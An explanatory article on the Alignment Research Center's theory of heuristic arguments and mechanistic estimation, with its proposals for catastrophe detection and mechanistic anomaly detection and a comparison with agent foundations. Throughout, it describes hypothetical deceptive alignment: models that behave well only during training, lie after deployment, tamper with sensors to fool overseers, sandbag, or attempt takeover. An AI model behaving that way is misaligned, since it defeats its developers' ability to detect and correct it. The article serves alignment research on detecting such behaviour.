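# The Alignment Research Center's theory of heuristic arguments and mechanistic estimation, compared with agent foundations

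## What is ARC's theoretical programme, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Its researchers are looking for algorithms that use the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine what the network computes) to predict how the network will behave, including on inputs that nobody has tried. Developers today learn how a model behaves mostly by running it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a physicist who visited for two weeks, compares ARC's approach to bridge building, where engineers certify a bridge by giving quantitative physical reasons to expect it to stand, rather than by noting that bridges seldom collapse.

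ARC's programme borders on two established fields, mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. Mechanistic interpretability analyses trained networks to find the algorithms inside them. One well-known example is the induction head, a circuit in language models that makes B more likely to follow A if the sequence AB has already appeared in the text. People can read and discuss such a finding, but it describes only a small part of what the model does. Formal verification, which comes from software and chip design, proves mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification allows. ARC considers proof too strict a standard for large networks.

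In 2024 ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* described the programme as an attempt to combine interpretability and formal verification. ARC takes from interpretability the idea that internal structure explains behaviour, and from verification the idea that a machine should process the explanation. Most interpretability research aims at a partial, human understanding, whereas ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of a "full, algorithmic understanding". An explanation in this sense is a formal string, written π, which may be as long as the network itself and just as hard for a person to understand. Formal verification requires a proof, but ARC accepts a heuristic argument, which is a reasoned but unproved case for the value of some quantity. A further consideration can overturn it.

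This target is more ambitious than what much of the interpretability field now aims for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues reported that over the previous year Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems with more direct practical use.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function: a list of numbers goes in and a list of numbers comes out. The kind that ARC has studied most is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates two operations. It forms weighted sums of its input numbers, and then it applies one fixed, simple function to each sum separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With L hidden layers the whole network is

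M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ( W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ( W⁽²⁾ φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ) … )

where x is the list of n input numbers, φ is ReLU, and each W is an n-by-n table of weights. The letter θ stands for all the weights together. In the public contest that ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) opened, n is 256 and there are eight hidden layers, which makes about half a million weights. Large language models have a more elaborate design and may have trillions of weights, but they too are functions of this general sort.

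A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A loss function measures how bad the network's outputs are on training examples. The gradient, found with calculus, is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. The training program repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The trained network does its task, but no one has written down how. ARC hopes to build the explanation π in parallel with training, noting each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

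### Averages and sampling

Most of ARC's questions are about an expectation, the average of a network's output over some distribution of inputs. Probabilities are a special case. If a function returns 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, its expectation is the probability of harm.

The standard way to estimate an expectation is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs N random inputs through the network and averages the results. The mean squared error of that estimate is the variance of a single output divided by N. The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples.

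A toy network shows how an average output can be calculated without running the network. It takes two numbers a and b and returns ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). At most one of the two terms can be positive, so the output is the distance between a and b. If a and b are drawn independently from the standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1), their difference follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and the average distance is 2/√π, about 1.128. A Monte Carlo estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.085, and reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take about 730,000 samples.

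ARC calls the first kind of calculation a mechanistic estimate. It is derived from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the cases already checked. For a network of realistic size, the estimate has to be an approximation. Mike Winer, one of ARC's researchers, concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", though he and his colleagues mostly know what they would count as mechanistic.

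Sampling does worst on rare events. If one input in a million triggers a harmful output, a test of a thousand random inputs will find no harmful outputs 999 times out of 1,000.

The rarity may also be deliberate. In the hypothetical case called deceptive alignment, a model has goals its developers did not intend, and it behaves well in training and testing because that serves those goals, for instance by getting it deployed. It would misbehave only where it expected to succeed. The contest announcement gives this kind of worry as the reason for looking inside models, since a highly intelligent system may not fall for "honey pots", test situations designed to tempt it. If it did not, both the individual samples and their average would look fine.

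### Checking, certificates and advice

ARC states several of its conjectures in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast computing time grows with input size. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough boundary for what is feasible. Trying every input of a circuit with 100 input bits would take about 10³⁰ runs, which is far outside that boundary.

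NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. "Does this circuit output 1 on some input?" is in NP, because any such input is a certificate. coNP is the class for which every "no" has a short certificate of this kind. "Does this circuit output 0 on every input?" is in coNP, because any input on which the circuit outputs 1 certifies a "no". It is much less clear what could certify a "yes" to that question. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are, some true statements of the form "this never happens" have no short certificate.

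Claims about a model's safety often have this form, so the distinction matters to ARC. The string π, which ARC also calls advice, serves as the certificate, and a verifier or estimator receives it along with the network. Textbooks mostly use "advice" for a string that depends only on the length of the input, but π can be different for every network. ARC is betting that any behaviour too striking to be chance has a reason that a short string can convey, and that a sensible default guess will do where no such reason exists. This bet does not require every true "never" to have a short certificate.

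An explanation of a trained network could exist but be too hard to find, so ARC also conjectures that an algorithm could find one in about the time it took to train the network. This second conjecture looks riskier than the first. Mathematicians have long experience of finding reasons for surprising patterns, but nobody has experience of doing so at the scale of a modern network.

### How the programme developed

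- 2021: Paul Christiano founded ARC. Its early report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) asked how to get a model to report things it knows but does not reveal in its ordinary outputs.
- 2022: *Formalizing the presumption of independence* posed the problem of a general theory of heuristic arguments. The presumption in the title is the habit of treating two quantities as uncorrelated until a reason appears to think otherwise.
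- 2024: A run of papers and posts dealt with scoring explanations, hidden backdoors in models, and the chance of very rare outputs. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others published work on short proofs about small models. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* set out how the pieces fit together.
- 2025: ARC reorganised its work around a single goal, to estimate network outputs at least as well as random sampling does. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, this is always possible.
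- May 2026: A paper on wide MLPs with random weights gave estimates more accurate than sampling without running the network once. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, likened it to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step, and expected that step to be much harder.
- June 2026: ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the contest on random MLPs, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.
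- Mid-2026: Christiano returned to ARC as executive director.

Christiano earned his doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he still lists himself as a technical advisor. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory, was ARC's executive director in late 2025, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. He stayed on as vice president of research. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. The visiting physicist found that ARC runs much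 like a university computer science group, where people spend the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

In September 2026 Christiano also became a full member of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, and of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on both boards, but the announcement is more exact and the better authority. In his government post he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

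Christiano did not leave ARC for this. Patel (2026) introduced him as ARC's head in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview of 16 November. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said in the interview that the risk of AI systems taking over within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. A takeover that soon would leave little time to finish ARC's programme, whose base case is still incomplete. As of mid-November, the latest post on ARC's blog was Winer's overview from June.

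### Agent foundations

The other tradition of alignment theory in this comparison, agent foundations, grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason, decide, and keep or change their goals. Its typical questions, which don't mention neural networks, include how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, what it should choose when other agents can predict its reasoning, whether it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and whether it would let people correct its goals. MIRI's researchers held that without answers to such questions nobody could say clearly what a safe agent would be, let alone recognise one. Christiano argued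 for a different starting point in a 2016 essay, which *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits. He wrote that very capable AI might arrive without any fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence, and that alignment research should make that case a priority. ARC's programme fits that advice because it starts with whatever network gradient descent produces and aims to predict what it will do. MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024, and work on agent foundations has since continued mostly outside it.

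## How would predicting a network from its weights make it safer?

ARC came to study explanations because of a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), its first technical report. They imagined a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after a given sequence of actions, and a planning algorithm that picks the sequence with the best-looking prediction. ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. One plan keeps the diamond on camera by keeping thieves out. Another lets a thief take it and tampers with the cameras so they keep showing a diamond. Both plans lead to the same predicted footage. A model good enough to predict the footage from theKind of plan that involves tampering must represent the tampering somewhere, but a person can't detect it from the model's output, a video of a diamond.

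A natural remedy is to train the model to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, by rewarding answers that people judge correct. Such training could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Wherever people can check the facts, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases nobody can supply the right label. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of reliably getting the direct translator, and the 2021 report left it open.

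Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that predicts the evaluation does just as well in training as one that reports its beliefs. In their example, an AI weather reporter receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and must also say whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The developers can score its answers only against what they observe.

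The theorem shows only that behavioural training isn't certain to produce honest models. It might still do so often, or even usually, and researchers are still trying to improve the odds. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for instance, proposes training a language model under a range of oversight qualities, so that developers can use the model's idea of an ideal evaluator at deployment. ARC instead uses more than the model's behaviour, an option the theorem leaves open.

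### The catastrophe-detector scheme

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, Eric Neyman sketched a simple alignment scheme that shows where predictions from weights would come in. M is the model that the developers want to align. C is a catastrophe detector, which reads an output of M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. A developer might build C out of several language models that investigate each output at length. D is a probability distribution over inputs. The scheme revolves around one number,

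E[ C(M(x)) ], with x drawn from D,

which is the probability that C classes M's output as catastrophic on an input from D. One optimiser adjusts D to raise this number, and so hunts for situations in which M misbehaves. Another adjusts M to lower it. Machine learning researchers call this kind of contest adversarial training.

Neyman considers the scheme a fine start but not a complete plan. If M is smarter than C, it may find catastrophic outputs that C classifies as harmless. This is the vault problem with C in place of the person watching the screen. Even if C were perfect, sampling would miss very rare failures, and an estimate of zero would give neither optimiser a direction to move in.

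Knowing the structure can help estimate the probability of rare failures. Suppose that C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, that each holds on one input in a million, and that an analysis of M, C and D shows the conditions to be independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by plain sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knows the structure needs about three million, a million for each condition. Real networks won't divide up so neatly, but ARC aims for the same kind of reduction in sampling more generally through its work on low probability estimation and the matching sampling principle.

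The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has two ideas for dealing with the fooled detector. Mike Winer's overview for ARC describes one, an overseer that learns whatever the model learns. A model might discover a refrigerant that works better than existing ones but destroys the ozone layer, and a detector without the relevant chemical knowledge would approve it. ARC would add each fact to the advice string π as the model learned it in training, so the estimator would have the chemistry it needs to include the harm in its estimate. People have asked Winer whether this amounts to training a second model that is honest by construction, and he thinks that is very loosely right.

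ARC's other idea is mechanistic anomaly detection, a test of whether an output looks good for the usual reason.

### How mechanistic anomaly detection would work

Christiano set out the method in late 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Christiano wanted to find inputs that the network handles in a strange way, whether or not the inputs themselves are strange. In the vault, the procedure would go like this:

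1. Collect a training set of cases in which the diamond appears safe and tampering is absent or extremely rare.
2. Find an explanation π, in terms of the weights and the inputs, for the model's frequent prediction of a safe-looking diamond. Roughly, the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays put.
3. Choose a small number ε that exceeds the share of training cases in which the diamond looked safe for a bad reason.
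4. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning a selection of the mechanisms in π, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on the training set. Any one of these could be the full set of good reasons.
5. Given a new input on which the diamond appears safe, find the sub-explanation from step 4 that accounts for the least of that appearance. If it accounts for very little, treat the input as suspect.

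As an invented example, suppose that in 90% of the training cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 9.94% the lock stops a thief, in 0.05% a guard dog does, and in 0.01% someone has tampered with the cameras. If ε is 0.02%, a sub-explanation can leave out the tampering but nothing else, so the procedure flags a new case of tampering and passes a new case in which the dog stops a thief. If ε is 0.1%, a sub-explanation can leave out the dog as well, so the procedure flags both cases. ε therefore has to be above the rate of tampering and below the rate of every good mechanism. Christiano gives an extreme case in which a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond on camera and ε is one in a billion. The procedure then can't distinguish any single good mechanism from tampering.

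The selection in step 4 must also resemble picking terms out of a sum. If a sub-explanation could leave out any individual case, it could always leave out the one being checked, and every input would look suspect.

The method is attractive because a thief apparently cannot beat it by being thorough. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but for a different reason. The original explanation was that the same atoms stayed where they were. Now the picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance.

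Christiano hoped that the same test would catch deceptive alignment. He imagined a video predictor whose real aim is to increase the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately, because accuracy keeps it in use. After deployment it gives false answers that help a robot rebellion. Its answers in training vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, but its later answers vary with its strategy. If a detector could tell these sources of variation apart, the developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano noted that this is inadequate if even a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

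### False alarms and "usual" betrayals

The procedure may also flag an honest solution because it is new. If no thief ever came during training, a clever defence against the first one is as unfamiliar as tampering. Christiano suggested fixing this with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the camera and the plate agree because the diamond's presence causes both readings. That remains true when a clever defence keeps the diamond in place, whereas a thief who tampers has to doctor the camera and the plate separately.

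The repaired procedure considers only sub-explanations that explain each reading on the new input, then checks how little of the agreement between the readings they can explain. With a clever defence, any such sub-explanation has to include the diamond's presence, which also explains the agreement, whereas with tampering, a sub-explanation can explain both readings without explaining why they agree. In 2022, Christiano set the idea aside until ARC had worked out what its explanations would look like.

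In 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. He could not begin to say how the method would work, and he sensed that no one else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The five steps above can't yet be carried out on a real network, because nobody knows how to list the mechanisms in an explanation or calculate what share of an effect each one accounts for. The vault example works only because its percentages are invented. *MAD Agenda*, written outside ARC, proposes candidate conjectures for mathematicians to prove or refute.

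The fullest criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who was a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and whose posts ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond. The AI system shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond drops back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond has then stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would count this case as normal but camera tampering as anomalous. He expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expected them only for more outlandish events. He also doubts that this disagreement means much while nobody has an algorithm to test. In a reply to Matolcsi's companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's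 agenda* (2025), one ARC researcher named false positives among the objections that worried him most.

Deceptive alignment raises the opposite difficulty, that the detector could miss a betrayal. A scheming model behaves well in training and later betrays its developers for the same reason, to gain power in the long term. A broad reading of "the usual reason" would therefore count the betrayal as normal, while a narrow reading would bring back the false alarms. Christiano's paperclip example depends on an explanation detailed enough to separate changes in belief from changes in strategy, and Matolcsi never understood why ARC thinks a suitable level of detail has to exist. This problem looks more serious than the nanobot one, because developers can tolerate some false alarms but the detector's main purpose is to catch betrayals.

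ARC has studied an easier version of the problem, called safe distillation, in which anomalies are clearly defined. A trusted model T solves tasks by slow reasoning. A faster model U solves the same tasks but may be a schemer. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would have given, and the detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes to run. Matolcsi is pessimistic about even this version. If T is an exhaustive search through all possible continuations of a chess game and U is a strong neural chess player, they often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine which parts of U's activations would correspond to which parts of the search.

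Matolcsi also reports a later proposal, which relies on half-finished tampering leaving contradictory evidence. If the AI system carries out only half of an honest defence, it may lose the diamond, and every camera will show an empty vault. If it carries out only half of a plan to tamper, one camera may show a diamond and another none. Developers could therefore have the predictor work out the results of partial plans and look for contradictions. Matolcsi likes the idea but sees little connection between it and heuristic explanations. It also fails when the robber tampers with the cameras. If an honest system defends only half of them, the robber can tamper with the rest, so the pictures conflict and the developers wrongly blame the system. ARC had no answer to this problem when he wrote.

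He also worries that a system could hire people, or build a second AI system, to do the tampering. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, written after he returned to ARC, Christiano agreed that an aligned system might fail to align the systems it builds. ARC would offer it the same techniques it offers human researchers, without promising that every later system will be aligned.

Experiments on simpler tasks have had mixed results. In 2022 Christiano recommended backdoors as a first test, because the experimenter trains the model to react to a hidden trigger and so knows which outputs have an abnormal cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models with deliberately planted quirks. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers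 thought the technique might suit low-stakes uses only. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead compares new outputs with a set of trusted examples. It uses influence functions, which measure how far two inputs depend on the same parameters, to judge whether a new output comes from the same mechanisms as the trusted ones. Neither approach uses explanations of ARC's kind, so these results bear more on the difficulty of the task than on ARC's method. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies the bottleneck as current tools' inability to tell which mechanisms are active on an input, though they can tell which features are. That would be a problem for ARC too.

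### Winer's pipeline

The plan Winer describes can start without anomaly detection, which he lists as optional. An estimator would estimate the probability of catastrophe from the network's weights, the advice that ARC had recorded during training, and a description of the likely inputs. Winer counts both a direct coup and the sabotage of a successor model's training as catastrophes. The developers would then train the model to lower this estimate until it was acceptably small.

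ARC has a reason from cryptography to watch the training run rather than wait for the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way to scramble any program so that no polynomial-time observer can learn more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no feasible analysis of them would help, but an observer who had kept a record during training would already know the network's structure.

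Estimating a model's behaviour also requires knowing what inputs to expect. The weights don't show, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC would learn such things from samples. The programme distrusts sampling, but Winer defends it here because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised people's questions for that purpose unless someone has poisoned the data. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan, and Winer calls the choice of what to align the model to the plan's most neglected part.

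Knowing the mechanism helps in the last step, training against the estimate. Suppose one model is honest and a second tells the truth only when it detects that it is in training. Their outputs on the training inputs are identical, so any loss calculated from those outputs is identical too, and gradient descent does not favour the honest model. An estimate calculated from the weights can differ between the two, because the second model's computation includes a check for whether it is in training, and the estimator can work out what the model would do if the check gave the other result. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) uses this case to show how an explanation could predict where a model will stop being accurate. A loss that included the estimate would penalise the second model before it had told any lies.

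Training against any detector also favours models that it fails to catch, so the estimator has to keep working when models are trained against it. Winer thinks this is possible only if ARC has monitored the training process.

Christiano gave a more concrete picture when readers of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess program would be good for. It should let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out, though it would not teach anyone chess. If the program sometimes decides not to play well, its predicted chance of winning should drop in those positions, even though the word "trying" would not appear in the results. Similarly, developers could estimate the probability that investigating an incident would reveal something horribly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when a model attempts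 a takeover. The exception is a takeover that no investigation would uncover, as in the example of the vault with doctored cameras, and ARC still needs something like anomaly detection for that case.

### The case for a backup plan

Christiano argues for working on something so unfinished because he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He sees most current research as trying to shape how models generalise from their training, stop malicious behaviour through monitoring and control, or detect misalignment. He fears that methods of the same type will fail together. If very capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers set up the details, all the work on generalisation fails at once. Monitoring stops working when people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after it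 is pointed out. Detection may reveal a problem that nobody knows how to fix. Existing work would then provide only months or years of extra time, most of it spent on emergencies, so Christiano wants people to start thinking about a new method before that happens.

One commenter could not make sense of the estimate, because Christiano says in the same post that today's systems are not aligned with human intent. The commenter asked in what sense today's methods could then "scale", saw no deployed technique with a chance of scaling further, and thought that most alignment work consists of building training environments only vaguely associated with good behaviour. Christiano answered that methods "break down" when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He said that today's systems don't push existing methods to their limits.

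If the commenter is right, the need for a new method is much greater than the 20–30% figure implies. Christiano acknowledged a stronger argument against ARC in the same exchange. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, applying existing methods better would be more useful than developing a new one.

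He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of takeover by a relative couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

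## What is a heuristic argument, and can one be made precise?

All of ARC's intended uses for explanations need a program that converts explanations into numbers. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked what such a program could look like. They started from a style of reasoning that number theorists have used informally for about a century, and their first example was twin primes.

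Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A number close to n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding up these probabilities for every n up to a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs. The total grows without limit as the range gets longer, so under this assumption we should expect infinitely many twin primes.

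The two events aren't quite independent, though. If n is an odd prime, then n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Only one in every three consecutive values of n makes both n and n + 2 indivisible by 3. The chance is therefore 1/3, rather than the 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that independence would give, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer to 1. Together, the corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which raises it to about 8,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

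Even after these corrections, the original argument remains a reasonable guess from the patterns people had noticed by then, whereas a counterexample invalidates a proof. The guess relied on the presumption of independence, the default rule of estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially this form in 2012.

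A new consideration can overturn the estimate completely. The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but this ignores the fact that one number in each pair is even. The probability of 1 reflects only chance and does not include the risk of overlooking such a connection. An estimate can also miss by chance alone. The simple argument predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four, but a difference this small needs no further explanation.

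Heuristic estimates for Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, have had both small and large revisions. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same whole number turns one solution into another, so solutions are not independent, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it, first to 1.7% and then to 2.2%.

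For n = 3, the method gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist, and predicts about three with a and b up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The real reason is that an algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider this case unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ also has no solutions. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and in 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong.

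To see how widely this reasoning applies, they sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged for themselves which arguments were convincing.

The method works outside number theory too. Suppose 15 billiard balls start on the left half of a frictionless table and move in random directions. To follow them exactly, we would have to track a probability distribution over 60 numbers, the positions and velocities of all the balls. If we assume the balls are independent, we only need a distribution over four numbers, the position and velocity of a single ball. This gives almost exactly a 50% chance that most of the balls are on the left after 20 seconds, and the calculation would take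 no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules. The estimate misses the rare case in which every ball starts out moving parallel to the dividing line and so stays on the left.

### From arguments to an algorithm

A heuristic estimator, written G(Y | π), has two inputs. Y is a formal expression for a real number, such as the number of twin primes below a million or the average output of a network. π is a formal argument about Y, or a set of such arguments. The estimator must efficiently compute a single number, the best guess at Y given π.

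The estimator is modeled on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a statement. Like a verifier, which doesn't search for proofs, the estimator doesn't search for arguments, so its output is only as good as the arguments it receives. The main difference is that a verifier can't confirm a statement without a valid proof, while an estimator always returns a number, even when π is empty.

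*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, the estimator assigns equal probability to each value from 0 to 9 for every digit, so its estimate of Y is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument that computes the digit for √101, which is 5, changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Adding the digit for √102, which is 4, brings it back to 90. Once the arguments cover all twenty digits, the estimate is the exact answer, 78.

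The 2022 paper proposed six conditions for a good estimator:

- Constant expectations: G(c | π) = c for any constant c. No argument should change the estimate of a number that is already written down.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π). Without this, the estimate of a total would depend on how someone had split it up.
- Respect for proofs: for any proof that Y ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments come with it. This makes heuristic arguments at least as expressive as proofs.
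- Independence of irrelevant arguments: an argument with no bearing on Y leaves the estimate alone. Otherwise anyone could sway the estimate with padding.
- Invariance to repetition and rearrangement: only the set of arguments matters. Hearing a reason twice gives no further reason.
- Presumption of independence: if the arguments give no reason to connect X and Y, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π). This supplies a default guess where knowledge runs out.

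The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to connect".

Even the simpler conditions rule out some tempting designs, such as an estimator that takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so their sum is 1. The midpoint estimator gives each product 1/2, for a total of 2, which violates linearity.

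Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, and they doubted that meeting them would be enough to make an estimator reasonable. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the arguments mathematicians find valid and rejects spurious ones. If a good informal argument concludes that Y is about μ, it should have a formal version π for which G(Y | π) is about μ, and the estimate should stay close to μ even when an adversary adds other arguments.

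Nobody has a definition of "spurious" either, so they proposed testing estimators on cases where a large revision would astonish experts. Any argument that greatly changed the predicted number of twin primes would be a major discovery in number theory, so one that appears to change it that much is probably spurious. An estimator with the right answers written into its code would pass any fixed test, so they wanted to keep some examples secret. They believed that every fully precise estimator available at the time would accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

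The definition also counts a program that averages a thousand random samples as a heuristic estimator, which ARC doesn't want. Christiano and colleagues tried to separate deductive estimators, which work forwards from the definition of Y, from inductive ones, which infer a pattern from examples. Suppose Y is the sum of f(x) over 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and someone calculates f for a thousand of them and gets 7 every time. An inductive estimator would conclude that the other values are probably 7 too. A deductive one would correct its estimate only for those thousand terms. Banning randomness wouldn't exclude inductive estimators, because a program can choose its samples by a fixed but random-looking rule, which reveals just as little about why f returns 7. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of the distinction in 2022, and ARC still lacked one in 2026, when Winer admitted that it can't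 define "mechanistic".

### Propagating estimates through a circuit

Boolean circuits make a good test case because they are simple and explicit. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The crudest method, mean propagation, goes through the gates in order and estimates the probability that each one outputs 1, treating its two inputs as independent. For an AND gate, it multiplies the probabilities that the two inputs are 1.

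In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so mean propagation estimates the probability that the circuit outputs 1 as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The circuit actually outputs 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 1/8. Mean propagation ignores the fact that both inner gates use x₂, which makes each more likely to output 1 when the other does. It goes wrong for the same reason in the example from Christiano and colleagues, where it estimates 30/64 and the true value is 2/8.

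Covariance propagation also keeps track of how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if they are independent. Write A for x₁ AND x₂, and B for x₂ AND x₃. The method then runs as follows:

1. The variance of x₂, its covariance with itself, is 1/4.
2. Since A is x₁ times x₂, the covariance of A with x₂ is the mean of x₁ times the variance of x₂: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.
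3. Since B is x₂ times x₃, the covariance of A with B is the covariance of A with x₂ times the mean of x₃: 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16.
4. The mean of A AND B is the product of the two means plus their covariance: 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

This is the right answer. In general, the method has to estimate how three values interact from information about pairs alone. It treats the values as jointly Gaussian, meaning they follow a many-dimensional bell curve. In this circuit, the resulting estimate happens to be exact.

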